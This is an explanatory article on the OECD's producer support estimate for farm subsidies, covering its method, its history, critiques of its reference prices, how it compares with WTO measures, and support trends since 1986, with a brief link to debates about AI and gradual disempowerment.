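# OECD producer support estimates and the long decline of farm support

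## Farm support and the shrinking weight of farming

Farm support is money that government policy transfers to farmers from everyone else. Part of it is paid from the public budget. Another large part comes through higher prices. When a government makes imported produce more expensive or keeps it out, domestic prices rise and shoppers pay the difference. The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries) has estimated these transfers every year since the 1980s. Its central measure, the producer support estimate, is the total transferred to individual farmers in a year through higher prices and payments.

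Total support in 56 countries passed USD 950 billion in 2025, a record, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026). Besides the producer support estimate, that total includes public spending on services to farming as a whole, such as research and inspection, and budget subsidies to people who buy food. The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) puts total support in 54 countries at USD 842 billion a year for 2022–24, with 74% going to individual farmers. China provided about 44% of the support to farmers, the European Union 16%, the United States 6% and Japan 4%.

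### How governments support farmers, and who pays

The largest form of support raises the prices farmers receive. Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne at a country's border and the government puts a $50 tariff on each imported tonne. Importers must then charge $250 to cover the tariff, and domestic farmers can charge the same. If the country consumes 10 million tonnes a year and its own farmers grow 6 million, consumers pay an extra $500 million. Farmers get $300 million of this, and the treasury collects the other $200 million on the 4 million tonnes imported. An import quota, which caps the quantity imported, also raises the price, but importers may keep some or all of the money the treasury would have collected.

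The government could instead get farmers the same $250 by paying them $50 for every tonne they grow, leaving the market price alone. The price of bread would not change, and taxpayers would bear the whole cost of $300 million. The OECD's *Agricultural Support* (2004), a briefing for lay readers, illustrates the choice with two real wheat policies. Japan, which imports wheat, used tariffs. The United States exports wheat, so a tariff would do little for its growers, and it paid them by the tonne, among other things. A given rise in price is worth the same to farmers either way and has the same effect on how much wheat they grow. The OECD therefore adds the two kinds of transfer together, although only the payments appear in government accounts.

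A government guarantees farmers a minimum price by buying whatever the market will not take at that price. It usually needs a tariff or quota too, because cheap imports would otherwise displace the home crop and leave the government buying far more of it. Consumers pay the higher price, and taxpayers pay to store the surplus or to sell it abroad at a loss with an export subsidy.

Governments also support farmers by lowering their costs. They rebate the tax on farm fuel, charge less than usual for irrigation water, lend at low interest or pay part of the fertiliser bill. Taxpayers fund all of this, partly through government spending and partly through forgone revenue. Some of the benefit goes to the companies that sell fuel, seed and fertiliser.

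Finally, many payments have little or nothing to do with how much a farmer grows now. Governments pay by the hectare, by the head of livestock, according to what a farm produced in some past period, or to make up for a bad year. Some also pay for particular ways of farming. Switzerland, for example, pays farmers for each animal kept in housing with room to move about. Here too taxpayers bear the cost, and the amounts appear in the public budget.

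Export taxes and export bans work against farmers by holding domestic food prices below world prices, so that farmers in effect subsidise consumers. India and Argentina do this on a large scale, and the OECD estimates that such policies cost farmers USD 179 billion a year in 2022–24. The USD 842 billion mentioned above excludes these losses because it measures positive support, which counts only what farmers and the sector gain. Net support subtracts the losses.

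Consumers in rich countries long paid for most farm support. The OECD (1999) estimated in *Agricultural Policies in OECD Countries* that in 1998 they paid two-thirds of total support in the OECD area through higher prices, and taxpayers paid the rest. In the early 2000s farm policy cost consumers in OECD countries 18.1% of their spending on farm products, valued at the farm gate. By 2022–24 that share had fallen to 1.9%, according to the OECD. Both figures subtract public food aid, nearly all of it American in recent years, so some of the fall may reflect growth in that aid rather than cheaper food. Higher prices still moved USD 77 billion a year from consumers to farmers in OECD countries in 2022–24.

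### Farming's share of output and jobs

Farming has meanwhile become a small part of the economies that support it. The OECD reports that in 1986–88, the first years of its current series, agriculture produced 2.8% of member countries' GDP and employed 8.7% of their workers. By 2023, farming, forestry and fishing together made up 1.45% of OECD members' GDP, according to the World Bank.

Farming, forestry and fishing provided about 4.2% of jobs in the OECD in 2024, a share calculated by dividing employment in the sector by total employment. Employment in the sector averaged 27.8 million over the four quarters of that year, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, an OECD series that the US Federal Reserve republishes. Total employment was 662 million in May, according to an OECD outlook reported by the trade news site Fibre2Fashion. Farming's shares of output and jobs have thus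 both roughly halved since the late 1980s.

Farming's share of employment very likely fell more steeply than the OECD averages show, because today's average also covers newer members where farming employed a larger share of workers. The average for 1986–88 leaves out Poland, where more than a quarter of workers were in farming in 1989. It also appears to leave out Mexico, for which the OECD had no employment figure in those years. In 1992–94, 25.7% of Mexico's workers were in farming. Mexico's entry into the average probably explains why farming's share of employment in the OECD's table rises slightly, from 8.7% to 8.9%, between the late 1980s and the early 1990s.

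The averages also hide wide differences between countries. In 1986–88, when the OECD began to measure support, farming employed 2.9% of workers in the United States, 7.5% in the fifteen countries that made up the European Union in the late 1990s, 8.2% in Japan, 22% in Korea and 46% in Turkey.

Farming's share of OECD output had largely stopped falling by 2009. According to World Bank figures reproduced in IndexMundi's *OECD members*, it fell from 2.22% of GDP in 1995 to 1.40% in 2009 and has stayed around 1.5% since.

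### Where the estimate came from

The OECD's producer support estimate grew out of a trade dispute. After the Second World War, governments used trade barriers and price guarantees to increase food production. These policies and rapid technical progress produced surpluses, which governments stored or sold abroad with subsidies. World prices fell, the cost of storage and export subsidies strained government budgets, and trade barriers kept countries with low farming costs out of protected markets.

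In 1982 the OECD's ministerial council committed member countries to tackling the problems of farm trade and asked the organisation to study ways to achieve a "balanced and gradual reduction of protection for agriculture". Legg (2003), an OECD official who had worked on farm support since 1981, gives much of the credit to New Zealand's prime minister, Robert Muldoon, in the history *Agricultural Subsidies*. Legg points out that the ministers who took this step were responsible for economics, trade and foreign affairs, not agriculture. The pressure to measure and cut farm support came from outside the ministries that dealt with farmers.

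Cutting farm support in a gradual and balanced way requires a common unit for measures as different as tariffs, payments per tonne and cheap loans. The economist Tim Josling had worked one out in the 1970s for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). The OECD's *Producer and Consumer Support Estimates*, a user's guide to the data, lists two of Josling's FAO studies, from 1973 and 1975, and traces the idea behind them to Max Corden's theory of trade protection. In that theory, a tariff's "subsidy equivalent" is the payment per unit of output that would lead producers to grow as much as they do under the tariff. Josling extended the method to farm policies of every kind, so that all of a government's measures could be added into a single total.

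The OECD's staff adopted the concept in 1982 under the name "producer subsidy equivalent". After five years of studies and negotiation, the OECD published its first estimates in *National Policies and Agricultural Trade* (1987). That year ministers agreed to reduce farm support progressively, but allowed themselves to take "non-economic objectives" into account, a phrase Legg calls a "very elastic catch-all". *OECD and Agricultural Trade Analysis* lists yearly reports from 1988 onward.

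In 1987 the OECD defined the subsidy equivalent as the payment that would compensate farmers for the income they would lose if a government removed a policy. But its staff added up the money transferred, so the name was wrong from the start. The amount transferred is usually larger than the income lost, because farmers have to spend money to earn most kinds of support. The OECD later estimated that an extra dollar of price support raises a farmer's income by at most 25 cents, since the farmer must grow more to collect it. A dollar of support based on past production raises it by about 50 cents. The economist George Peters made the basic objection in 1988. The OECD redefined the measure in terms of transfers in 1990 but kept the old name for most of another decade.

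In 1998 member countries agreed to replace the term "subsidy equivalent" with "support estimate", and the OECD first used the new name in its report for 1999. The change was partly for accuracy. According to Legg, it was also meant to provide a neutral term, because some people argued that "subsidy" was unfair when part of the money bought public goods, meaning benefits such as environmental services that farmers provide but cannot sell. The OECD changed some of its methods at the same time and recalculated the whole series back to 1986. The new percentages were generally lower, so figures published before 1999 do not match those in use today.

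### Lasting influence or a late decline

Farming, forestry and fishing now employ about one worker in 24 in the OECD countries, but transfers to farmers there still averaged USD 234 billion a year in 2020–22, according to the OECD. In *Political Economy of Public Policies*, Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen call farm policy in developed countries "disproportionately important" relative to farming's small share of GDP and employment. A small group can still have political influence. Legg notes that policies for a single sector tend to create a few winners who each gain a lot, and many losers who each pay too little to organise against the policies.

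Yet support has shrunk as a share of gross farm receipts, which are the value of farm production at the prices farmers get plus government payments to them. It fell from more than 35% in 1986–88 to 13% in 2022–24. Farmers may have kept their political influence, since governments still send them hundreds of billions of dollars after most of their economic weight has gone, or that influence may be following their economic weight down decades later. Support kept falling as a share of receipts after 2010, when farming's share of GDP had already stopped falling. This is consistent with a long delay, but other things, such as a rise in world food prices, could produce the same pattern. Since 2023, by the OECD's latest count, total support across the countries it covers has grown faster than farm production.

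Whether farmers kept their influence as farming shrank matters to debates about AI because some people in those debates expect most workers to end up where farmers are now, with machines doing the work that once made governments and employers depend on them. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces their labour. If farmers kept their influence after losing their economic importance, that counts against the hypothesis. A late decline in their influence would suggest that influence can outlast economic importance only for a time.

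## How the producer support estimate is calculated and what it leaves out

The producer support estimate (PSE) consists of budgetary support, which is payments and tax concessions, and market price support, which is what farmers gain from higher prices. Market price support does not appear in any accounts, so the OECD estimates it by comparing domestic prices with border prices. Most disputes about the PSE concern this comparison. The OECD (2010) set out the whole method in a manual, with worked examples for analysts who want to repeat the calculation.

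As in the earlier example, a tariff raises a country's wheat price from $200 to $250 a tonne. This time its farmers grow 10 million tonnes a year and, for now, nothing else. The government also pays them $300 million a year from its budget.

### Estimating price support

The OECD compares prices only for a country's main products. It starts from a standard list of fifteen: wheat, maize, other grains, rice, rapeseed, soybeans, sunflower seed, sugar, milk, beef, sheepmeat, wool, pigmeat, poultry and eggs. It drops any that make up less than 1% of the country's farm production by value. If the rest make up less than 70% of production, it adds local products to bring the total up to that level. For Korea these include garlic, red pepper and Chinese cabbage. The Korean and Turkish lists still covered less than 60% of production in 2006–08, because farmers there grow so many different products.

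For each product, the OECD takes the average price farmers receive at the farm gate, which is $250 in the example. It then works out the reference price, which is what farmers would get if no policy affected the price. The calculation starts from a border price, which for imports is the price on arrival, including freight and insurance, and for exports is the price once loaded on the ship.

A border price is not directly comparable with a farm-gate price, because the goods have been transported and usually processed. Suppose imported wheat lands at $205 a tonne and costs $15 to move to an inland market, where a miller pays $220 for it. Getting domestic wheat to the same market costs $12 for transport from the farm and $8 for cleaning and drying, so a farmer competing with the import could get $200 at the farm gate. For an exported crop, the OECD subtracts all the costs between farm and port,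 since the farmer's wheat has to make the whole journey. Reliable figures for transport costs are scarce, and for most imports the OECD assumes that the two journeys to market cost the same and cancel out.

Differences in quality can also distort the comparison. The OECD usually assumes that traded and domestic goods are alike, but it adjusts the border price in a few cases where they plainly differ. Ukraine grew similar amounts of milling wheat, for bread, and feed wheat, for animals, but exported mostly the cheaper feed wheat. A comparison of average prices would have made its farmers look better protected than they were. If milling wheat sells for 20% more than feed wheat and makes up half the harvest but only a fifth of exports, the border price has to rise by about 6%. A last adjustment deals with weight. A tonne of live cattle yields about 0.53 tonnes of boneless beef, so the OECD takes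 the price of boneless beef, subtracts the cost of slaughter and transport, and multiplies the result by 0.53 before comparing it with the price of the live animal. In general:

Reference price = (border price × quality adjustment − processing and transport costs) × weight adjustment

When a country hardly trades a product, the OECD uses a price from elsewhere. As of 2010, it derived the border price of beef in Canada, Mexico and the United States from an Australian wholesale cattle price, and the border price of wool in Norway and Iceland from what New Zealand farmers received. The choice of reference price affects the estimate. In the wheat example, each dollar added to it reduces price support by $10 million.

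Sometimes no usable farm-gate price exists either, as in the poultry and sugar industries, where one company may own every stage from farm to factory. The OECD can compare wholesale and border prices instead, but it must then decide how much of the gap reaches farmers. Suppose wheat costs $300 a tonne at wholesale and $250 at the border, a gap of one-sixth of the wholesale price. If the whole gap reaches farmers, they gain $50 a tonne. If they gain only one-sixth of the $250 they receive for their wheat, that is about $42 a tonne, and estimated price support for the country's wheat falls from $500 million to $417 million. The OECD prefers the first assumption where the food chain is competitive and the second where processors or traders are likely to keep part of the gain.

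The OECD counts a price gap only where a policy could explain it. If a country has no tariff, quota, export subsidy, price guarantee or similar measure for a product, the OECD sets the gap to zero. It does the same when the gap has the wrong sign, for example when domestic wheat is cheaper than imported wheat despite a tariff, or when an exported crop sells below the border price although no tax or ban holds exports back. In those cases it assumes that something other than farm policy explains the difference. As of 2010, this rule applied to Brazilian beef, coffee and soybeans and to Chinese apples, pork and peanuts, among others.

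The OECD acknowledges that the rule works in only one direction. Bad roads or quality differences can also make domestic prices look too high, and those gaps stay in the estimate as long as there is a tariff to attribute them to. This probably makes the estimates somewhat too high overall.

In the example the gap is $50 a tonne. Multiplied by 10 million tonnes, it gives price support of $500 million. The OECD then subtracts what farmers themselves contribute. Some governments charge producers a levy as part of a price support scheme, as the European Union did with dairy farmers who exceeded their milk quotas. Livestock farmers also lose when policy raises the price of feed. If they bought 2 million tonnes of the country's wheat, they would pay an extra $100 million for it, and the OECD would subtract that sum, the excess feed cost, from the price support for meat and milk. Otherwise the national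 total would include $100 million that had only moved from one group of farmers to another. The OECD counts only home-grown feed here, although a tariff makes imported feed dearer too. For each product, then:

Market price support = (farm-gate price − reference price) × output − producer levies − excess feed cost

In the last step, the OECD extends the result to products it has not measured. Suppose the country also grows fruit and vegetables worth $1 billion a year. Price support for wheat is 20% of the value of the $2.5 billion wheat crop. The OECD assumes the same 20% for everything else and adds $200 million. If no policy protects fruit and vegetables, the estimate is $200 million too high, and if they have more protection than wheat, it is too low. The OECD chose its fifteen standard products partly because governments aimed most of their support at them, which suggests that the estimate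 is more often too high than too low. The problem was larger before 1999, when the OECD also extended payments this way. Since then it has extended only price support and counted payments in full from the records.

### Adding payments and taking the percentage

The OECD counts a payment or tax concession as budgetary support if farmers are its only or main intended beneficiaries. Its purpose does not matter, so a payment for maintaining hedgerows counts in the same way as a payment for growing wheat. Tax relief open to every small business does not count, even if it helps farmers a great deal.

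Some of this support never appears as government spending. Russia charged farms less for electricity than it charged factories, and the OECD estimated the benefit by multiplying the price difference by the amount the farms used. When a government writes off farmers' debts, the OECD spreads the sum over the years in which the debts built up.

With price support of $500 million and payments of $300 million, the example works out as follows:

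PSE = market price support + budgetary support = 500 + 300 = $800 million

Gross farm receipts = value of production at farm-gate prices + budgetary support = 2,500 + 300 = $2,800 million

%PSE = PSE ÷ gross farm receipts = 800 ÷ 2,800 = 28.6%

The value of production already includes the price support, because the OECD values the wheat at $250, so only the payments need adding. The percentage does not depend on the form the support takes. If the government removed the tariff and paid farmers $800 million instead, the wheat would be worth $2,000 million, receipts would still be $2,800 million and the %PSE would still be 28.6%. But the gap between domestic and border prices also changes with world prices and exchange rates, so the percentage can change even in a year when policy stays the same.

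Studies of earlier periods mostly use a different measure, the nominal rate of assistance (NRA), which compares support with what production would be worth at border prices. In the example that is $800 million divided by $2,000 million, or 40%. The same support therefore looks much larger as an NRA than as a %PSE. The value at border prices is what remains of gross farm receipts once all the support is taken out, which gives the conversion:

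NRA = %PSE ÷ (1 − %PSE)

The two measures are close when support is low, but the gap between them widens as support rises. A %PSE of 13%, the recent level in OECD countries, corresponds to an NRA of 15%. A %PSE of 35%, roughly the level of the late 1980s, corresponds to an NRA of 54%, and a %PSE of 50% corresponds to an NRA of 100%. The %PSE can approach 100% but exceeds it only if production has a negative value at border prices, while the NRA has no upper limit. The conversion is exact only if both measures cover the same products and policies.

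### Net support, consumers and the total

Where policy holds farm prices down, the OECD records negative price support. Suppose the country also grows 4 million tonnes of rice, and an export tax holds the price at $350 a tonne when the reference price is $400. Rice growers lose $200 million a year, which reduces net support to $600 million but leaves positive support at $800 million. Net support therefore shows whether policy favours farmers as a whole, whereas positive support counts only what it gives to the farmers it favours.

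Positive support to producers across 54 countries came to USD 624 billion a year in 2022–24, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025* (2025). Of this, USD 334 billion was price support and about USD 290 billion was budgetary support. Subtracting the USD 179 billion that producers lost from low prices leaves net support of USD 445 billion. Whether these losses are subtracted matters much less for the long series on OECD members, because most of the losses arise in India and Argentina, which are not members.

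The consumer support estimate measures how the same price gap affects consumers. Suppose people in the wheat-growing country use 12 million tonnes a year, of which they import 2 million. Leaving the rice aside, the tariff costs them $50 a tonne, or $600 million. Farmers receive $500 million of this, and the treasury collects the other $100 million on imports. If the government also spends $50 million on food aid for poor households, the consumer estimate is minus $550 million. The OECD divides this by spending on the crop at farm-gate prices, after deducting the food aid, which gives minus 18.6%. This is close to the burden the OECD estimated for its members in the early 2000s.

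The total support estimate adds services such as farm research and inspection, along with the food aid, to the PSE. If the government also spends $100 million on these services, the total is 800 + 100 + 50 = $950 million. The $600 million that consumers lose is not added separately, because the farmers' share of it is already in the PSE. Consumers pay $600 million and taxpayers $450 million, and subtracting the $100 million that the treasury gets back through the tariff gives the same total. In 2022–24, services made up 13.3% of positive total support, and subsidies to consumers made up 12.5%.

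The cost of storing surplus crops counts as a service to farming as a whole, so it appears in the total but not in the PSE. Until 1999 the OECD included such services in the PSE. The total measures the full cost of farm policy, while the PSE is the better measure of what reaches individual farmers.

### The dispute over border prices

Critics of the PSE object that the border price may be low because other governments subsidise their farmers. Suppose foreign subsidies have pushed the reference price of wheat down from $220 to $200. Measured against the undistorted price of $220, the tariff would be worth only $30 a tonne. Price support would be $300 million instead of $500 million, and the %PSE would be 21.4% instead of 28.6%. In this way, one country's subsidies can increase the support that the OECD reports for another.

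*The Paradox of Agricultural Subsidies* (Wise 2004), a Tufts University working paper, gives two examples. One comes from a 2001 study of dairy support by Maurice Doyon and colleagues. The OECD then measured every country's milk prices against the price New Zealand farmers received, because New Zealand had gone furthest in abolishing subsidies. But New Zealand's dairy board set its export prices to compete with heavily subsidised European exports, so European subsidies lowered the reference price too. When Doyon and colleagues used the American milk price instead, estimated support to European dairy farmers in 1992–99 fell from 166 to 17 euros a tonne. The famous claim that the average European cow received more than two dollars a day was based on the OECD's figure, and using the American price cuts that amount by about nine-tenths.

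Nine-tenths is too much to attribute to distorted prices, however, because the American price was far from a free-market one. The OECD estimated that American dairy farmers received $191 a tonne in support in 1999, almost the same as the $190 in the European Union. Doyon and colleagues chose the American price because economic models suggested it would change least if all countries freed their dairy trade. They offered it mainly for comparison and accepted that no reliable world price for milk existed. Their calculation also put New Zealand's support at minus $317 a tonne in 1999, which would mean that dairy farmers there were in effect heavily taxed.

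Stefan Tangermann, the agricultural economist who then headed the OECD's work on farming, replied in 2003. According to Wise, he saw no justification for using the American price and called the negative results "absurd". Doyon and a co-author, Gouin, answered that negative support made sense because farmers who had to match prices lowered by European subsidies were in effect subsidising their own customers. Such farmers do lose money, but the cause is European policy, and the PSE measures what a country's own policies transfer to its farmers. Tangermann therefore had the stronger argument on this point. In 2005 the OECD nevertheless stopped using New Zealand's farm price as the standard for every country's milk.

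Wise's other example, Mexican maize, is harder for the OECD to answer. The OECD compared Mexican prices with the export price of American maize at the Gulf of Mexico and estimated that support made up 34% of Mexican maize growers' receipts in 1998–2001. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American research and advocacy group, calculated that American maize was selling abroad for 18–33% less than it cost to grow and ship. When Wise adjusted the reference price for this difference, Mexico's price support for maize fell from an average of 4.5 billion pesos a year to minus 720 million, and total support fell to 18% of receipts.

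Production cost is a doubtful substitute for a market price. It includes the cost of land, which subsidies push up, and farmers can sell below full cost in a bad year without government help. Wise's more damaging point is that from 1996 Mexico let in far more American maize than its import quota without charging the tariff it was entitled to, and by 1999 it had closed the state agency that supported maize prices. If little was left to keep imports out, something other than policy probably explained much of the price gap, and the OECD's method could not separate the effect of policy from other causes. Differences in the maize may have contributed, since Mexicans mainly eat white maize and most American maize is yellow.

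In the OECD's fuller reply, *Is the Concept of the Producer Support Estimate in Need of Revision?*, Tangermann (2005) defended the PSE as the only internationally comparable source on farm support and argued that people often misread it, partly because they looked only at a few headline totals. Josling and Tangermann (1989), in *Measuring Levels of Protection in Agriculture*, had already warned that a level of protection does not measure a policy's effects, since the same level can have different effects depending on how farmers and consumers respond.

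Wise agrees that people misread the figures. Campaigners in the early 2000s spoke of $300 billion a year in farm "subsidies" in rich countries, although about 70% of producer support in OECD countries in 1999–2002 came through prices. Cutting farm budgets would have left most of this support in place. To end it, governments would have had to open their borders.

The OECD justifies using the border price on the grounds of opportunity cost. A miller in the example could buy foreign wheat for the equivalent of $200 a tonne at the farm gate, whether or not foreign subsidies had lowered that price. The tariff forces the miller to pay $50 a tonne more, and the PSE is meant to measure that transfer. It does not estimate what wheat would cost if every government ended farm support, which would require a model of the world market.

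Measuring support against the current border price gives a good estimate of what farmers would lose if one country withdrew its support alone. The total across many countries is a weaker guide, because if they all withdrew support together, the border price would rise and farmers as a group would lose less than the total suggests. Comparisons over time are also less reliable. When a large exporter cuts its subsidies and the world price rises, measured support falls in any country that guarantees its farmers a fixed price, even if that country has reformed nothing. Payments avoid this problem because the OECD takes the figures from government budgets. According to the OECD, payments account for most of the increase in support in OECD countries since 2023, so distorted border prices cannot explain most of that increase.

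Wise also objects that the method assumes competitive markets, but in many countries a handful of companies buy most of the crop. British farmers' milk prices fell by some 40% after deregulation, but shoppers saw few reductions. The OECD would have recorded a smaller transfer from consumers, although dairies and shops had kept most of the difference. This objection weakens the consumer estimate more than the PSE. The OECD uses "consumer" to mean the first buyer of the crop, such as a flour mill, and makes no claim about shop prices. The farm-gate price already reflects any price cut that buyers have forced on farmers, so the PSE is distorted mainly where the OECD has to work from wholesale prices.

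The percentage PSE measures how heavily farmers depend on policy, but it can hide differences in how much money they receive. In 1999–2001 the PSE for maize was 47% of receipts in Mexico and 46% in the United States, but American growers received $262 a hectare and Mexican growers $160, because American fields yielded about three times as much.

### Costs, exemptions and mandates

The PSE is a gross figure. If farmers spend $100 million meeting the conditions attached to the $300 million of payments in the example, the OECD still counts $300 million. A payment that only covers the cost of planting a hedge leaves the farmer no richer, but it adds as much to the PSE as an unconditional payment of the same size. The PSE therefore overstates the benefit to farmers, and by more where governments attach more conditions to their payments.

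The OECD does not add to receipts the value of things farmers provide without selling them, such as attractive landscapes or flood protection, or subtract the value of the pollution they cause, because countries have no agreed way to price them. Some people argue that it should do both. The OECD counts a payment for environmental work as support and adds the same sum to receipts, which treats the cost of the work as a rough stand-in for its value.

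Other omissions make the PSE too low. Regulations enter it only if they lead to a payment or a price gap. A production limit that raises prices counts, as does compensation for the cost of a new environmental rule. An exemption from such a rule does not, although it may be worth as much to farmers. American federal law, for example, has exempted farm employers from paying overtime since 1938, and it does not require pollution permits for rainwater that runs off fields or water that drains from irrigated land. Farmers save money under each of these exemptions, but they receive no government payment and their crop prices need not differ from the border price.

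The producer support estimate should in principle include the benefit farmers get from cheap irrigation water, but it often leaves this out because the benefit is hard to estimate. The OECD needs to know what another buyer would pay for the same water, and it is hard to find one that takes water of similar quality and reliability at the same time of year. The OECD also leaves out special social security terms for farmers, because it has not been able to establish whether the benefits are specific to farming.

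Biofuel mandates are a larger omission. Since the mid-2000s the United States has required fuel companies to blend biofuel into petrol and diesel, and about a third of the American maize crop now goes to make ethanol. The extra demand raises the price of maize at the border as well as at home, because foreign buyers compete for the same crop. The OECD measures price support as the difference between those two prices, so it finds none. Suppose a country that exports wheat freely adopted a mandate that raised the world price from $200 to $220 a tonne. Its farmers would gain $200 million a year on 10 million tonnes, but its PSE would not change. A mandate can also reduce the support measured in other countries. If another country guaranteed its farmers $250 a tonne, the difference between that price and the world price would shrink from $50 to $30.

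These omissions affect the long decline in the %PSE differently. The American overtime exemption is older than the series, so leaving it out understates support in every year but cannot explain the decline. Biofuel mandates began partway through the series. If farm lobbies gave up some tariffs and price guarantees and won mandates instead, the %PSE exaggerates how much they lost.

### Why World Trade Organization figures differ

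The World Trade Organization (WTO) also publishes figures on farm support, but they serve a different purpose from the OECD's and often differ greatly from them. Under an agreement that took effect in 1995, WTO members accepted limits on the kinds of domestic support that distort trade most, and they report their spending to show that they have kept within them. The limits apply to a measure called the Aggregate Measurement of Support.

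Mittenzwei and Josling (2012) compared the OECD and WTO systems in *Comparative analysis of data frameworks for agricultural policy analysis*. Both systems include a measure called market price support, but they calculate it differently. The OECD compares actual domestic prices with current border prices. The WTO calculation applies only where a government sets an official price for a product. It compares that price with a fixed external reference price, which for most members dates from 1986–88, so it need not use market prices.

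The WTO rules also exempt many payments. The "green box" covers payments that should distort trade little or not at all, such as disaster relief, environmental payments that cover no more than the farmer's extra costs, and income support that does not depend on what the farmer grows. The "blue box" covers payments under programmes that limit production. The OECD counts all of these in the PSE if they go to individual farmers.

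The results can differ widely, as the wheat example shows. Suppose the fixed reference price is $150 a tonne and the whole crop is eligible for the official price.

| Policy | OECD producer support ($ million) | WTO support subject to limits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff and an official price of $250 a tonne | 500 | 1,000 |
| Tariff alone, with the market price still at $250 | 500 | 0 |
| $300 million paid by the tonne | 300 | 300 |
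| $300 million paid on a fixed area, with limits on production | 300 | 0 (blue box) |
| $300 million paid on past area, with no need to grow anything | 300 | 0 (green box) |

A government can thus remove $1 billion from its WTO total by abolishing the official price, even if the tariff keeps the market price the same for farmers and consumers. The tariff is still subject to WTO rules, but under separate commitments on market access.

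The two systems also classify some individual payments differently. Mittenzwei and Josling matched programmes one by one in Norway, Switzerland, the United States and the European Union for 1995 to 2009. Under the OECD's classification, many of the payments that governments had placed in the green box required farmers to produce something. Such payments may encourage production and so affect trade after all.

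Part of the disagreement comes from who classifies the support. Governments fill in their own WTO reports, often years late, and other members can question them in meetings whose minutes the WTO publishes. The OECD's staff compile the PSE every year under common definitions, but member countries have to agree to the final figures, and those discussions are not public. The PSE is the better source for following farm support over several decades, because a government cannot lower it just by abolishing an official price or moving a payment into an exempt category.

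## The record since 1986

### The OECD average

In 1986–88, producer support made up 35.2% of gross farm receipts in OECD countries, according to data the OECD released in 2025. The share fell to 28.3% in 2000–02, 18% in 2010–12 and 13.2% in 2022–24. It was just under 13% in 2023–25, according to a Spanish news report on the OECD's November 2026 edition (Ruíz Simón, 2026, *Las ayudas a la agricultura subieron casi un 15% en dos años*). The share fell fastest in the 2000s, by about one percentage point a year, compared with half a point a year before then and slightly less than half a point a year since 2010–12.

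Producer support in OECD countries hardly changed in dollar terms, averaging USD 230 billion a year in 1986–88, USD 217 billion in 2000–02 and USD 220 billion in 2022–24. Meanwhile, the annual value of farm production rose from USD 596 billion to USD 1,529 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices were more than two and a half times as high in 2023 as in 1987, so support in 2022–24 was worth well under half as much in real terms as in the late 1980s.

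### Why published figures differ

Many accounts give about 37% for 1986–88 instead of 35%. The higher figure comes from older editions of the OECD's yearly report. The OECD has since recalculated the average, because governments correct their data and because it adds new members to the averages for past years wherever it has the figures. The OECD had 24 members in 1986–88, but its average for those years now covers 31 countries, including later members such as Korea and Poland. The other seven of today's 38 members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia) have no data for that period.

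New members explain very little of the decline since 2000. The average for 2000–02 already covers every current member except Latvia and Lithuania, and the percentage has more than halved since then.

The OECD also revises its estimates for recent years. In the 2025 edition, producer support was 13.5% of receipts in 2023 and a provisional 14.0% in 2024. If both figures still stood, an average just under 13% for 2023–25 would mean that support fell below 11.5% in 2025. Yet the OECD reports that payments to farmers in its member countries have risen since 2023. Either price support fell sharply in 2025 or, more probably, the OECD has revised the earlier years downwards. The drop from 13.2% in one edition to just under 13% in the next is therefore weak evidence that support is still falling.

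The choice of countries and of what to count produces much larger differences. The table gives five figures for the same years, all from the 2025 edition.

| Measure | 2000–02 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer support in OECD countries, net (% of gross farm receipts) | 28.3 | 13.2 |
| Producer support in all 54 countries, positive (% of gross farm receipts) | 20 | 12.6 |
| Producer support in all 54 countries, net (% of gross farm receipts) | 18.2 | 9.0 |
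| Total support in all 54 countries, positive (% of production value) | 29 | 18 |
| Total support in all 54 countries, net (% of production value) | 27 | 14 |

In the OECD's summary tables, only the series in the first row goes back to 1986–88. In 2022–24, policies that hold prices down cost farmers in OECD countries only USD 0.4 billion a year, but across all 54 countries they lowered producer support by 3.6 percentage points of gross farm receipts. Total support is a higher percentage than producer support because it covers more and because the OECD divides it by the value of production alone, leaving out the budget payments that gross farm receipts include.

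The OECD's summaries of its 2025 report give different figures for the decline. At the launch, the OECD (2025) announced that total support had fallen from 29% of production value at the start of the century to 18%. The executive summary gives 27% and 14%. The OECD labelled these "positive support", but they match the net totals in the report's tables.

Press coverage often uses an average for all the countries in the report. Agro Napló's *OECD* (2017), an article in a Hungarian farming magazine, put producer support at 16% of receipts across 52 countries in 2014–16, down from 21% two decades earlier. That 16% is not directly comparable with the 35% for 1986–88, which covers a different group of countries.

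### Differences between countries

The OECD adds up support in all its members and divides the sum by their combined gross farm receipts, so the United States affects the average far more than Iceland does. Support in individual countries can be far above or below this average. The table shows producer support as a percentage of gross farm receipts. The figures for 2008–10 are from the OECD's 2011 edition, as reported by Agri Marketing, an American trade magazine, and those for 2023–25 are from Ruíz Simón.

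| | 2008–10 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 60 | over 40 |
| Switzerland | 56 | over 40 |
| Japan | 49 | over 35 |
| Iceland | 48 | 52 |
| Korea | 47 | over 40 |
| European Union | 22 | 17.4 |
| United States | 9 | 8 |

Support made up 60% of gross farm receipts in Norway, so farmers there received two and a half times what their output would have earned at border prices. Norway, Switzerland, Japan, Iceland and Korea all import much of their food, so their governments can raise farm prices with tariffs. Iceland is the only one of the seven where the percentage is higher than in 2008–10. The two columns come from different editions, so revisions may account for some of the difference.

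Japan has the longest record of the high-support countries. According to the OECD, policy provided 63% of Japanese farmers' receipts in 1986–88 and about 46% in 2015–17, when the prices they received averaged 72% above world levels. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2021* reports a share of 41.1% for 2018–20, and Food Industry Network's *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* reports 32% for 2022–24. The share then rose to over 35% in 2023–25. It has nearly halved since the late 1980s but is still about the same as the OECD average was then.

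The percentage was already much lower in the European Union and the United States in 2000–02, at just under 30% and just under 20% respectively. American support had fallen to 9% by 2008–10 and has stayed near that level, while European support kept falling. The Union had 15 members in 2000–02 and now has 27, no longer including the United Kingdom, so the European figures do not cover a fixed group of farmers either.

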